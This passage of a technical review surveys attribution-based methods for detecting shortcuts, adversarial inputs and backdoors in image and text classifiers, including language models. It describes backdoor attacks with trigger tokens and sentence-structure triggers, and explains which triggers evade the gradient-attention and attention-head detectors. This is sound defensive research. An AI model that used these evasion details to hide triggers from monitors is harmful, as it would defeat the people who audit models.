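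The Fisher analysis behind the separability score τ might do better, because it also accounts for the spread within each cluster. In the example, it would pick out the direction of the patch even when the patch adds only 1, because the value in that direction doesn't vary among images with the patch or among images without it. But Fisher analysis needs clusters to start from, and Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on these networks to see whether it would find the right ones.

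### Ten coloured digits

They tested SpRAy on the coloured digits, training a separate network for each of the ten digits they coloured. They linked each relevance map to its four nearest neighbours, split the maps into two clusters and calculated τ. As an independent check, they coloured every validation image and recorded each network's predictions. A network that had learned the colour as a shortcut would misclassify many other digits as the one coloured in training.

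| Coloured digit | Did the maps separate? | Effect of colouring every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Yes | Accuracy below 30%, with many images mistaken for the coloured digit |
| 1 | Yes | Comparatively little confusion |
| 2, 4 | No | Little or no sign that the network had learned the colour |
| 8 | No | Many images mistaken for an 8 |

Digit 8 counts as a miss because τ was close to zero even though the network had learned to treat the colour as a sign of an 8. Digit 1 is closer to a false alarm because the maps separated clearly even though the colour had less effect on the answers. Anders and colleagues do not comment on digit 5, whose maps did not separate clearly.

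SpRAy therefore flagged five of the six networks that the colour clearly misled. This is the most direct evidence that SpRAy can detect planted shortcuts, but the conditions were favourable. The colour covered the whole digit, a fifth of the images had it, and the researchers knew to ask for two clusters. Ten networks are also too few to estimate how often SpRAy would miss a natural shortcut.

### Do high scores point to shortcuts?

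Nobody knows the full list of shortcuts in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues checked τ against their own judgement. They inspected 103 of the 1,000 classes for likely shortcuts. These were the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Within each group, they used AUROC to measure how well τ ranked the classes with a likely shortcut above the others. The AUROC was high for the top 20 but close to chance for the other two groups, where likely shortcuts were sporadic.

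Anders and colleagues conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of a shortcut, but that a low τ does not rule one out. The results for the random classes suggest a more cautious reading. Those classes are the best guide to what an engineer would find in a new dataset, and among them τ was little help in deciding where to look. The researchers also judged only whether a class contained a plausible shortcut, not whether the network depended on it. The watermark on garbage trucks, for example, formed a distinct cluster but barely affected accuracy.

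Ranking the clusters within a class has similar limits. Anders and colleagues rank each cluster by how far τ falls when they leave it out. The cluster of male torsos in the class "swimming trunks" ranked only third of 32, and checking the top three clusters in every ImageNet class would mean examining 3,000 clusters.

In a newer and harder test, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* trained image classifiers on small datasets in which the shortcut almost always accompanied the label. It then tested correction methods with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy's difficulty with very small groups is a serious weakness here, because a more consistent shortcut leaves fewer exceptions to form a second group. If 990 of 1,000 horse pictures had a tag, only ten would be left to show that the model treats untagged horses differently.

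Engineers can also cluster explanations that refer to training examples instead of pixels. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups cases with similar influence explanations, which describe how training examples affected the model's behaviour on each case. The method is designed to find coherent groups of errors, but a shortcut causes few errors when the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data.

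### One explanation at a time

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, report a largely negative result for single explanations, but they did not test clustering. They used networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds, and planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

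The researchers first confirmed which networks relied on a shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that a network had not assigned to the shortcut's class, then counted how often its answer changed to that class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the shortcut. Normal networks switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. The researchers then compared relevance maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag.

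The table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network relies on the tag: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network: similarity to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
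| Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All three methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more (0.76) than those of the network that used the tag (0.71). Someone looking at these maps could easily think the network uses a feature that it ignores.

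The last row simulates an engineer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer to the problem, but the numbers are hard to interpret. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.35 and 0.37 indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ between the two networks. However, maps from two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, so the comparison needs that baseline.

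The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. No attribution method reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and tested for it. A relevance map shows where a network found its evidence, so a highlighted background can look much the same whether the network responded to the blur or to the grass. If none of the maps differ between these two cases, clustering them can't separate the cases either.

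Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw relevance maps, some saw influential training examples, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user chooses. A control group saw only the predictions. The classifier was normal in some conditions and relied on a shortcut in others. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, so no type of explanation led them to clearly reject it. Even among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

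SpRAy removes one of the obstacles in this study. It uses the maps of every image in a class, so the tagged images are included even if nobody suspects the tag. It does not help with the blur, or with maps that highlight a tag the model doesn't use.

Some attribution methods did better in a test on chest X-rays, which also assessed single explanations. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 20% and 100% of the positive training images. They selected test images where the shortcut changed the prediction, then measured how many of the shortcut's pixels were among the 10% with the highest attribution. The best results came from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on maps it generates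 itself. SHAP was very good at finding tags but poor at finding the lines.

Gradient-based methods performed poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the shortcut, which is consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. Choosing SHAP over a gradient method might therefore improve the explanations being clustered. But the scoring relied on knowing where each shortcut was, so it does not show that a clustering algorithm, or a user unaware of the shortcut, would have noticed it.

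### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that the problem lies partly in how the earlier study measured success. They constructed an ideal heatmap, which highlights a planted stripe exactly when it should, and compared it with random noise. On the measure for untagged images, the ideal heatmap scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. The other similarity measures hardly separated the two either.

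Cardozo and colleagues propose to train a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on a shortcut. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{shortcut}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Real classifiers usually fall short of this limit, so the researchers report accuracy instead. They call it the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. The ideal heatmap scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

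For each planted shortcut (a square, a stripe or noise across the whole image), the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it was 72% to 83% accurate on a dataset of simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on one of coloured 3D scenes. On the 3D scenes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the shortcut, although a human observer could see no obvious clue in those heatmaps.

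This tests statistics over many explanations, so it bears more directly on clustering. It shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that a person would miss. But the classifier had a large advantage over SpRAy because it learned from 140 networks with known labels and the same shortcut as in the test, whereas SpRAy has one network and no labels. The results for unrelated images also suggest that the classifier detected general differences between networks trained on different data. Such differences could show that a network is unusual without showing what the shortcut is.

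### Comparing a model with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used statistics over many explanations without training a classifier, but they measured distances from normal models and did not cluster. They trained 12 reference networks that differed only in their random starting points. For an image $x$, let $z$ be the explanation from the network under test and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those from the reference networks. The anomaly score is the average distance from $z$ to the reference explanations, divided by the average distance between the reference explanations:

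$$A(x) = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j)}$$

This provides the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues needed for their comparison. A score near 1 means the network differs from normal networks about as much as they differ from each other.

Denain and Steinhardt tested methods on 24 anomalous networks in two ways. To detect an anomalous network, a method had to give it a higher average score, over 50 ordinary ImageNet images, than any reference network. To locate the anomaly, it had to give higher scores to images that triggered the unusual behaviour than to ordinary ones. The table covers six networks with backdoors and four trained on images with the correct class number printed in a corner. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight large regions of an image.

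| Method | Backdoored networks detected | AUROC for backdoor images | Shortcut networks detected | AUROC for shortcut images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 2 of 4 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94–0.99 | 4 of 4 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.95–0.99 | 1 of 4 | 0.53–0.55 |

Integrated gradients detected only one of the backdoored networks but almost always identified the images with the trigger. These results are compatible because the 50 ordinary images contained no triggers, so a backdoored network was unlikely to behave differently on them. An audit of ordinary data can therefore miss a backdoor that would be obvious in the explanation of a triggered image. The printed numbers were harder to locate, and Grad-CAM did little better than chance.

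All the methods did well on networks whose training was obviously abnormal, such as those trained on very noisy images. None detected a network trained without a particular class or one trained on photographs with blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt stress that they designed the tests to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. The reference networks were unusually similar to one another, and an engineer with a single large model would seldom have any.

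### Features that stand out in every map

Newer studies examine the other risk for clustering, that a feature can attract attribution even when the model has not learned to use it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added a misleading feature only to test data, so the model could not have learned it in training. In one experiment, the feature was a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. Several of the four methods they tested, which included SHAP and integrated gradients, shifted attribution towards the pixel.

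They treat this as a mistake by the explanation methods because they assume the pixel did not affect the model's predictions. That may not be entirely fair, since a network can respond to a feature that was absent from its training data. Occlusion, another of the four methods, scores a feature by how much the output changes when the researcher hides it, so it can only assign importance to a pixel that affects the output. Like most work in this area, the study evaluated individual explanations.

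In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) present more direct evidence about clustering. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't indicate the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

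Clark and colleagues then measured how much attribution the watermark's area received compared with the rest of the image. They used five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for the horse tag. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

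The same result held across whole collections of maps. For each type of network, the researchers used singular value decomposition to find the pattern that accounted for most of the variation among the maps of watermarked images. The watermark was clearly visible in each of these patterns, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. The researchers did not run SpRAy, but a feature this prominent could easily separate watermarked images from plain ones, whatever the network had learned.

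This does not prove that such clusters are meaningless, for two reasons. Clark and colleagues used the absolute values of the attributions, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The watermark also had some effect on networks that had not learned it as a shortcut. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. An attribution can correctly show that a feature affected an output even if the feature is not a learned shortcut.

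Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier successes, particularly the horse tag. That case holds up well, because erasing or pasting the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's answers, while the neural network's maps of the same photographs formed a single cluster. The coloured 1s are more doubtful. Their maps separated clearly although the colour had less effect on the network's answers, as one would expect if the colour stood out in the maps more than it influenced those answers.

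## Can the attribution of a single input give it away?

Clustering can only find strategies that recur, so a monitor that judges each decision as it arrives has to work with a single attribution. Work on altered and unfamiliar images, mostly from 2019 to 2023, looked for attribution scattered over far more features than usual. Work on backdoors looks for the opposite, a single feature that receives nearly all of the attribution.

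### Scattered attributions in adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err. The change is usually too small for a person to see. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found that it has a much more visible effect on the attributions. They use leave-one-out attribution, a form of occlusion that hides one value in the image at a time:

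$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class, $f_c$ is its probability, and $x_{(i)}$ is the image $x$ with its $i$-th value set to zero.

These scores vary more widely in altered images. Yang and colleagues measure the variation with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if an ordinary image with five pixels has the scores −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the middle half runs from 0 to 0.02, so the range is 0.02. If the altered image has the scores −0.20, −0.10, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.40, its range is 0.35, and any threshold between 0.02 and 0.35 separates the two. The size of the largest score doesn't affect this measure, so the ordinary image's range would still be 0.02 if its 0.30 were 0.90.

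Yang and colleagues conjecture that the attack moves the image into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes, where masking almost any pixel can shift the model's answer. An attacker can avoid that region by altering the image further, until the model is confident in its wrong answer. The interquartile range of the attributions then no longer detects the attack. To address this, they compute the same attributions for neurons in the middle layers, which still show signs of uncertainty, and use logistic regression to combine the interquartile ranges from many neurons into one score.

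This full version, called ML-LOO, is no longer a pure outlier detector, because the regression has to learn from examples of the attack. Yang and colleagues trained the regression on 1,000 altered images and their originals. ML-LOO is also slow, because it runs the model again for each value it masks. A 32 × 32 colour photograph contains 3,072 values, so it requires 3,072 extra runs.

The table shows how many altered images ML-LOO caught under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10. ResNet and DenseNet are two image network designs.

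| Data and network | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The AUROC hardly differs between the first row and the last, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate falls from 86% to 7%. ML-LOO's advantage over detectors that use activations was often modest. In the hardest case, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of activations had an AUROC of 0.916 and caught 61% of the altered images at 5% false positives, while ML-LOO caught 66%. Against another attack, which alters only a few pixels, ML-LOO had the higher AUROC on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet but caught only 12% at 1% false positives, while the activation detector caught 41%.

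Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used explanations from inside the network to detect the same kind of attack. They used SHAP to score every neuron in the second-to-last layer for every possible class, and called the resulting list a signature. A network with 64 such neurons and ten classes has signatures of 640 numbers. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the signatures of ordinary images from those of altered ones.

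The detector was based on the idea that a small alteration to an image of a car leaves robust features, such as the wheels, in place and adds faint patterns that the model associates with another class. One altered image of a car, which the model classified as a cat, had a mixed signature, with two of the five rows typical of cars and part of a patch typical of cats. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. It did about as well on types of attack missing from its training data.

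It is unclear how much the explanations contributed to this result. The step from the second-to-last layer to the class scores is linear, so without the final conversion of scores into probabilities, the 640 numbers would just be ten shifted and rescaled copies of the 64 activations. Fidel and colleagues did not train the same detector on the plain activations, which would have shown whether the explanations helped. They also left attacks tailored to their detector for later work.

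A re-test of another detector from the same period is a reason for caution about such early results. In 2018, Tao and colleagues published AmI, a detector for face recognition. It strengthens the neurons tied to features that people can name, such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags the image if the model's answer changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the original code with its default settings and caught 19% of the images in one attack, compared with the 97% originally reported. They could reproduce the higher figure only by changing one parameter, and other attacks needed different values of that parameter. Results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

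The original tests of AmI contained no clean images, so they could not reveal false positives. In one of Ma and Ye's experiments, a parameter value that caught all 1,320 images that fooled the model also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images the model recognised correctly, a false positive rate of 92%.

Some newer detectors don't need examples of attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a network traffic monitor trained only on the SHAP attributions of clean data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data and usually reconstructs unfamiliar data poorly.

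### Unfamiliar images

An image from outside the training data can also scatter the attribution. *GAIA* (2023) presents two scores that use this effect and don't need a trusted set. An image network has channels that each respond to one kind of pattern at different positions in the image. When the image is familiar, the gradient of the predicted class is zero at many positions, so those positions don't influence the answer. Far fewer gradients are zero when the image is unfamiliar.

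The first score, GAIA-Z, takes the share of non-zero gradients in each channel, squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root. If a familiar image has non-zero gradients at 25% of the positions in one channel and 50% in another, its score is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.56$. An unfamiliar image with shares of 75% and 100% scores 1.25. The second score, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each channel, which tends to be more extreme for unfamiliar images.

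On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, GAIA-Z missed only 3% of the unfamiliar ones, while the best competing method missed 26%. On CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z missed 29%, compared with 75% for the best competing method. On ImageNet, which was harder, GAIA-A did better than GAIA-Z but still missed 37%, compared with 32% for the best detector based on activations. *GAIA* also reports poorer results on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

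In a later comparison on publicly available networks, *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious weakness. On a network pretrained on a large general image collection and then trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z's average AUROC was only 0.64, while the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score, both applied to activations, reached 0.91 and 0.92. On one set of unfamiliar images, GAIA-Z's AUROC fell to 0.38, meaning it usually rated the familiar images as stranger than the unfamiliar ones.

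Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features smooth out the irregularities that such a score depends on. GAIA came closer to the best methods on networks trained from scratch. Engineers often start from a pretrained network, so a score that relies on irregularities in the explanation may fail on the models they use.

### Comparing a decision with typical ones

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do not assume that strange decisions have messy explanations. They compare each explanation with those typical of the predicted class. LRP first gives the relevance of every neuron in one layer, and the researchers treat each neuron as a concept, such as feathers, water or the colour red. For each class $k$, they then fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the relevance lists $\nu$ of the training images:

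$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each bell curve has a weight $\lambda$, a centre $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$. The centre is a prototype of one typical way of recognising the class. A decision is suspicious if $\log p^k(\nu)$ is low for the predicted class.

A mixture with several centres avoids the main weakness of the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose half the flamingos in the training data stand in water, with an average relevance of 0.7 for the water concept, and half stand on land, with an average of 0.1. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. A new picture with a relevance of 0.4 lies exactly at the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But under the mixture, it is 45 times less likely than a picture at the centre of either group.

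A reviewer can also see what is odd from the difference between $\nu$ and the nearest prototype. In one picture of a flamingo, the water concept had more relevance than usual and the red concept had less.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance works better than activations. They took groups of eight related animal classes, such as different cats, and tried to detect images from the other classes in a group. The AUROC, averaged over several layers, was between 0.71 and 0.83 for LRP relevance and between 0.54 and 0.61 for activations, depending on the network. This is good evidence that attributions can improve detection, because the rest of the detector was the same.

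The advantage was less consistent for images from unrelated collections. On networks that recognise bird species, the mixture had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three established detectors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a detector that uses only the model's output scores did slightly better than the mixture.

Like other outlier detectors, the mixture treats shortcuts that are common in the training data as typical. For ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a watermark. A blurred picture from another collection passed as a normal "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties were blurred. Pictures of cats sitting in cartons did stand out, but when the researchers allowed more prototypes, these pictures got their own. Whether a small group counts as an anomaly or a typical strategy therefore depends partly on how many prototypes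 the engineer allows.

### Why a trigger should dominate

A backdoored model changes its answer when the trigger appears, so the leave-one-out attribution of a one-word trigger equals the whole change in probability. Suppose a classifier gives a friendly film review a 4% probability of being negative, and adding the word "tq" raises this to 97%. Deleting "tq" lowers the probability by 93 percentage points, and probably no other word has nearly as large an effect. A single extreme score has little effect on the interquartile range that ML-LOO uses, so a backdoor detector has to use the largest attribution instead of the spread.

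This argument does not hold if the attacker inserts "tq" twice and one copy is enough. Deleting either copy then changes nothing, so both receive a score of zero. Shapley values would split the credit evenly between the copies.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a form of the premise for classifiers that vote over many small groups of features. Suppose a text has five words, the classifier votes on all ten pairs, and "positive" wins by seven votes to three. An attacker who replaces one word can influence only the four pairs that contain it, and must change at least three of their votes to make "negative" win. The replaced word must therefore belong to at least three of the pairs that voted for the new answer. Similar reasoning guarantees a minimum number of altered features among those with the highest scores. This helps locate a suspected alteration, but every clean text also has words with high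 scores.

Early image detectors used the premise to find small visible triggers. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of an image that most influences the model's answer, pastes it onto other images and checks whether the answers for those images change too. The paper reports strong results on two kinds of backdoored network and on adversarial patches, which are stickers or printed patterns that fool a network without a backdoor. Februus (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) cuts out the most influential region and fills the gap with a generative network before the model classifies the image again. Both methods use attribution only to choose a region and then test that region's effect on the output, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the horse tag onto a car.

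### A score for suspicious words

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, apply the premise to text classifiers. Their score combines two measures of how much each token, a word or part of a word, matters to the model. One is attention. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, every token distributes attention weights that add up to 1 among the tokens of the text. Let $\bar a_{k'k}$ be the weight that token $k'$ gives to token $k$, averaged over all layers and attention heads, the units that compute these weights. The other measure is the gradient of the predicted class's score $\ell$ with respect to $e_k$, the list of numbers that represents token $k$:

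$$A_k = \sum_{k'} \bar a_{k'k}, \qquad G_k = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k} \right\rVert_2$$

With $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ as the averages of these values over the text, the score of a token and the anomaly score $\psi$ of the whole text are

$$s_k = (A_k - \bar A) \cdot \frac{G_k}{\bar G}, \qquad \psi(x) = \max_k s_k$$

Each of the $n$ tokens gives out a total weight of 1, so $\bar A$ is always 1. A token can have a high score only if it receives more attention than average and has a large gradient.

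The following example uses invented numbers for the text "a warm tq funny film" and leaves out the marker tokens that such models add to every text. The average gradient is 0.5.

| Token | Attention received | Minus average | Gradient | Divided by average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| warm | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| tq | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.30 |
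| funny | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| film | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.12 |

The text's anomaly score is 3.30. Without the trigger, "funny" might receive an attention of 1.2 and have a gradient 1.6 times the average, which gives a score of 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. If that is the highest score in the clean text, a threshold of 1 separates the two versions.

When a text's score exceeds the threshold, the defence inserts or replaces one or two characters in the text's most suspicious tokens and runs the model again. Garbling the trigger "tq" in this way stops it from activating the backdoor. Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for a set of clean texts, except for ALBERT, where they chose the 65th.

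The experiments used film reviews from two collections, where the attacker wanted a "negative" verdict, and news stories, where the attacker wanted the label "World". The triggers were rare strings such as "cf", "mn" and "tq". Three attacks planted the backdoors. BadNets adds examples with the trigger and the wrong label to the training data, RIPPLES also adjusts the training to strengthen the backdoor, and LWS learns which words to substitute.

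The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the attacks still succeeded for each model across the nine combinations of attack and dataset. ONION is a filter that removes words a language model finds improbable, and PURE removes attention heads that behave abnormally.

| Model | Gradient-attention score | ONION | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 3–18% | 15–57% |
| DistilBERT | 0–9% | 3–21% | 18–99% |
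| ALBERT | 0–20% | 3–18% | 1–17% |
| RoBERTa | 0–27% | 3–100% | 3–99% |
| DeBERTa | 2–49% | 4–18% | not tested |

The new score did best overall and stopped every attack on BERT, but it did much worse on DeBERTa. In the worst case there, 49% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 4% under ONION, which checks only the text, not the explanation. A rare string like "tq" is conspicuous in both the input and the explanation, so these experiments do not test ordinary-looking inputs, where explanations should help most.

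### False positives and decisive words

Das and colleagues measured accuracy on clean texts but not the share of clean texts flagged, which can be estimated from their thresholds. With a cut-off at the 95th percentile, about 5% of similar clean texts will exceed it, or 1,250 of the 25,000 film reviews in their largest test set. For ALBERT, the share is about 35%, or 8,750 reviews.

These false positives do fairly little harm when the repair is automatic, because garbling one word seldom changes how the model classifies a review. Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the other defences. The worst exception was ALBERT under the LWS attack on the shorter film reviews, where clean accuracy was 82%, while every other defence kept it at 91% or above. The same flags would be a much bigger problem if a person had to read each text.

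This approach will probably always produce many false positives, because in ordinary language a single word often rightly decides the answer. In the review "a dreadful film", the word "dreadful" might receive an attention of 1.6 and have a gradient 2.33 times the average. Its score would be 0.6 × 2.33 = 1.4, more than four times that of "funny" and above the threshold of 1. The score is correct in that the verdict does depend on this word, but dominance alone can't show whether a word should have that much influence. An engineer who raises the threshold to let "dreadful" through will also let weaker triggers through.

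Longer texts can also produce higher scores. If one token received all the attention and had the only non-zero gradient, its score would be $n(n-1)$ in a text of $n$ tokens, or 6 for three tokens and 9,900 for a hundred. Clean texts won't reach these extremes, but a threshold based on short reviews could still flag too many long ones. The clean texts used to set the threshold should therefore resemble those the monitor will see.

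### Triggers without a single culprit

The dominance of a trigger also fades as it spreads over more of the text. Suppose $m$ tokens out of $n$ form the trigger and share all the attention and gradient equally. Each receives an attention of $n/m$ and has a gradient $n/m$ times the average, so its score is

$$s = \frac{n}{m}\left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right)$$

In a text of 20 tokens, a one-token trigger would score 380, a four-token trigger 20, and a ten-token trigger 2. A trigger that covers the whole text would score zero because no word stands out from the others, even though the attacker may control the model entirely.

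An attack called HiddenKiller uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger, so the attacker can rewrite a text without adding any strange words. Jin, Li and colleagues found that attention is more dispersed when the trigger is a whole sentence (*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, AAAI 2026). On a BERT model that judges film reviews, PURE reduced the success rate of BadNets from nearly 100% to 17%, but that of HiddenKiller only from 94% to 35%. PURE depends on attention heads that focus abnormally on single tokens, so the gradient-attention score may have a similar weakness. Das and colleagues tested only short triggers, arguing that people easily notice long ones, and did not try HiddenKiller.

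Jin and colleagues use a different sign, which is that many attention heads distribute their attention in almost the same way when a trigger is present. This may be because the trigger is such a simple cue that the model hardly needs the rest of the text. They measured the similarity between pairs of heads in backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2, where 1 means identical patterns. For HiddenKiller, the 99th percentile of these similarities was 0.89 on clean texts and 0.97 on texts with the trigger. For BadNets, it rose from 0.91 to 0.99. This measure doesn't require any token to dominate, so it can respond to both kinds of trigger. They propose checking every incoming text for unusually similar heads, then using the suspicious texts to help repair the model.

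A trigger based on meaning is even harder to detect. Suppose a model has learned to classify every review of a French film as negative. One review might mention Paris, another a director's name and a third the subtitles, so the attribution would highlight different, ordinary words each time. Those words could also affect a legitimate classification. Even if an engineer noticed the pattern across many reviews, the attribution for a single review would give little reason for suspicion.

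One possible approach is to look for the backdoor inside the model instead of in the words. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors in language models to a small number of attention heads. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the attacks' success by more than 90%. They also derived a single vector from these heads. Applying it to one internal representation could suppress the backdoor almost completely when the trigger was present, or activate it in nearly all cases when the text was clean.

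A trigger spread across a whole text might therefore still act through a few components, and an attribution to those components could be more concentrated than one to the words. But the components are easier to find for a researcher who planted the backdoor. Yu and colleagues first trained a probe to recognise the backdoor in the model's internal representations, which requires examples of the backdoor at work. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples and can only compare the components' attributions with those on trusted texts.

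## Can failure to attribute an output to trusted examples serve as the alarm?

When a trigger consists of many ordinary words, no single word stands out in the attribution. An engineer can instead attribute the output to trusted examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure how well such examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input. If a model classifies a picture as an aeroplane because of its wings, it should use the same parts of itself that it uses for trusted pictures of aeroplanes. If a planted trigger caused the answer, the trusted pictures can't account for it because the model uses other parts for them, and this failure raises the alarm. In principle, the method should work for a trigger of any size, from one pixel to the whole image.

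### From influence functions to altered models

The method comes from influence functions, which measure how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through shared parameters. The classical version estimates what would happen to the loss on a test example, $\phi$, if training example $i$ counted for slightly more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the formula

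$$\text{influence} = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, which it predicts for every input, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. After training on 1, 2 and 6, it predicts their average, 3. The loss on the 6 has a gradient of −3, the Hessian of the summed training loss is 3, and the loss on a test value of 5 has a gradient of −2. The influence of the 6 on the test loss is therefore −(−2) × (1/3) × (−3) = −2. Giving the 6 10% more weight should lower the test loss by about 0.2, and the exact decrease is 0.19.

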